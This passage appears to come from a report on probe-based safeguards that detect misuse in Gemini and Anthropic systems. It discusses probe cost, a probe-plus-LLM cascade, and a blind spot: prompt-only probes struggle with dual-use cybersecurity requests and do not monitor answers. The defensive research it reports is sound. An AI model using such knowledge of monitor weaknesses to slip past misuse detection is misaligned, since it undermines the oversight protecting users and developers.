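The developers that have described representation-level safeguards in their own systems use them to detect misuse, not to reroute harmful answers. Kramár and colleagues state that the probes described earlier now run in the public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic's system also relies on probes. Detection probably suits a hosted service better, because the company can retrain a small probe without changing the model, and can respond to an alarm by checking more closely instead of returning gibberish.

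Cost is another reason to use probes. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to check each prompt, with similar accuracy. They also tested using a probe to classify the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the uncertain ones. Passing on about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margin of error was wide.

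These probes classify only the user's prompt. That is hard in cybersecurity, where a network defender's request can look almost the same as an attacker's. Zou and colleagues' probes had monitored the answer as the model wrote it, but Kramár and colleagues leave such probes to future work.
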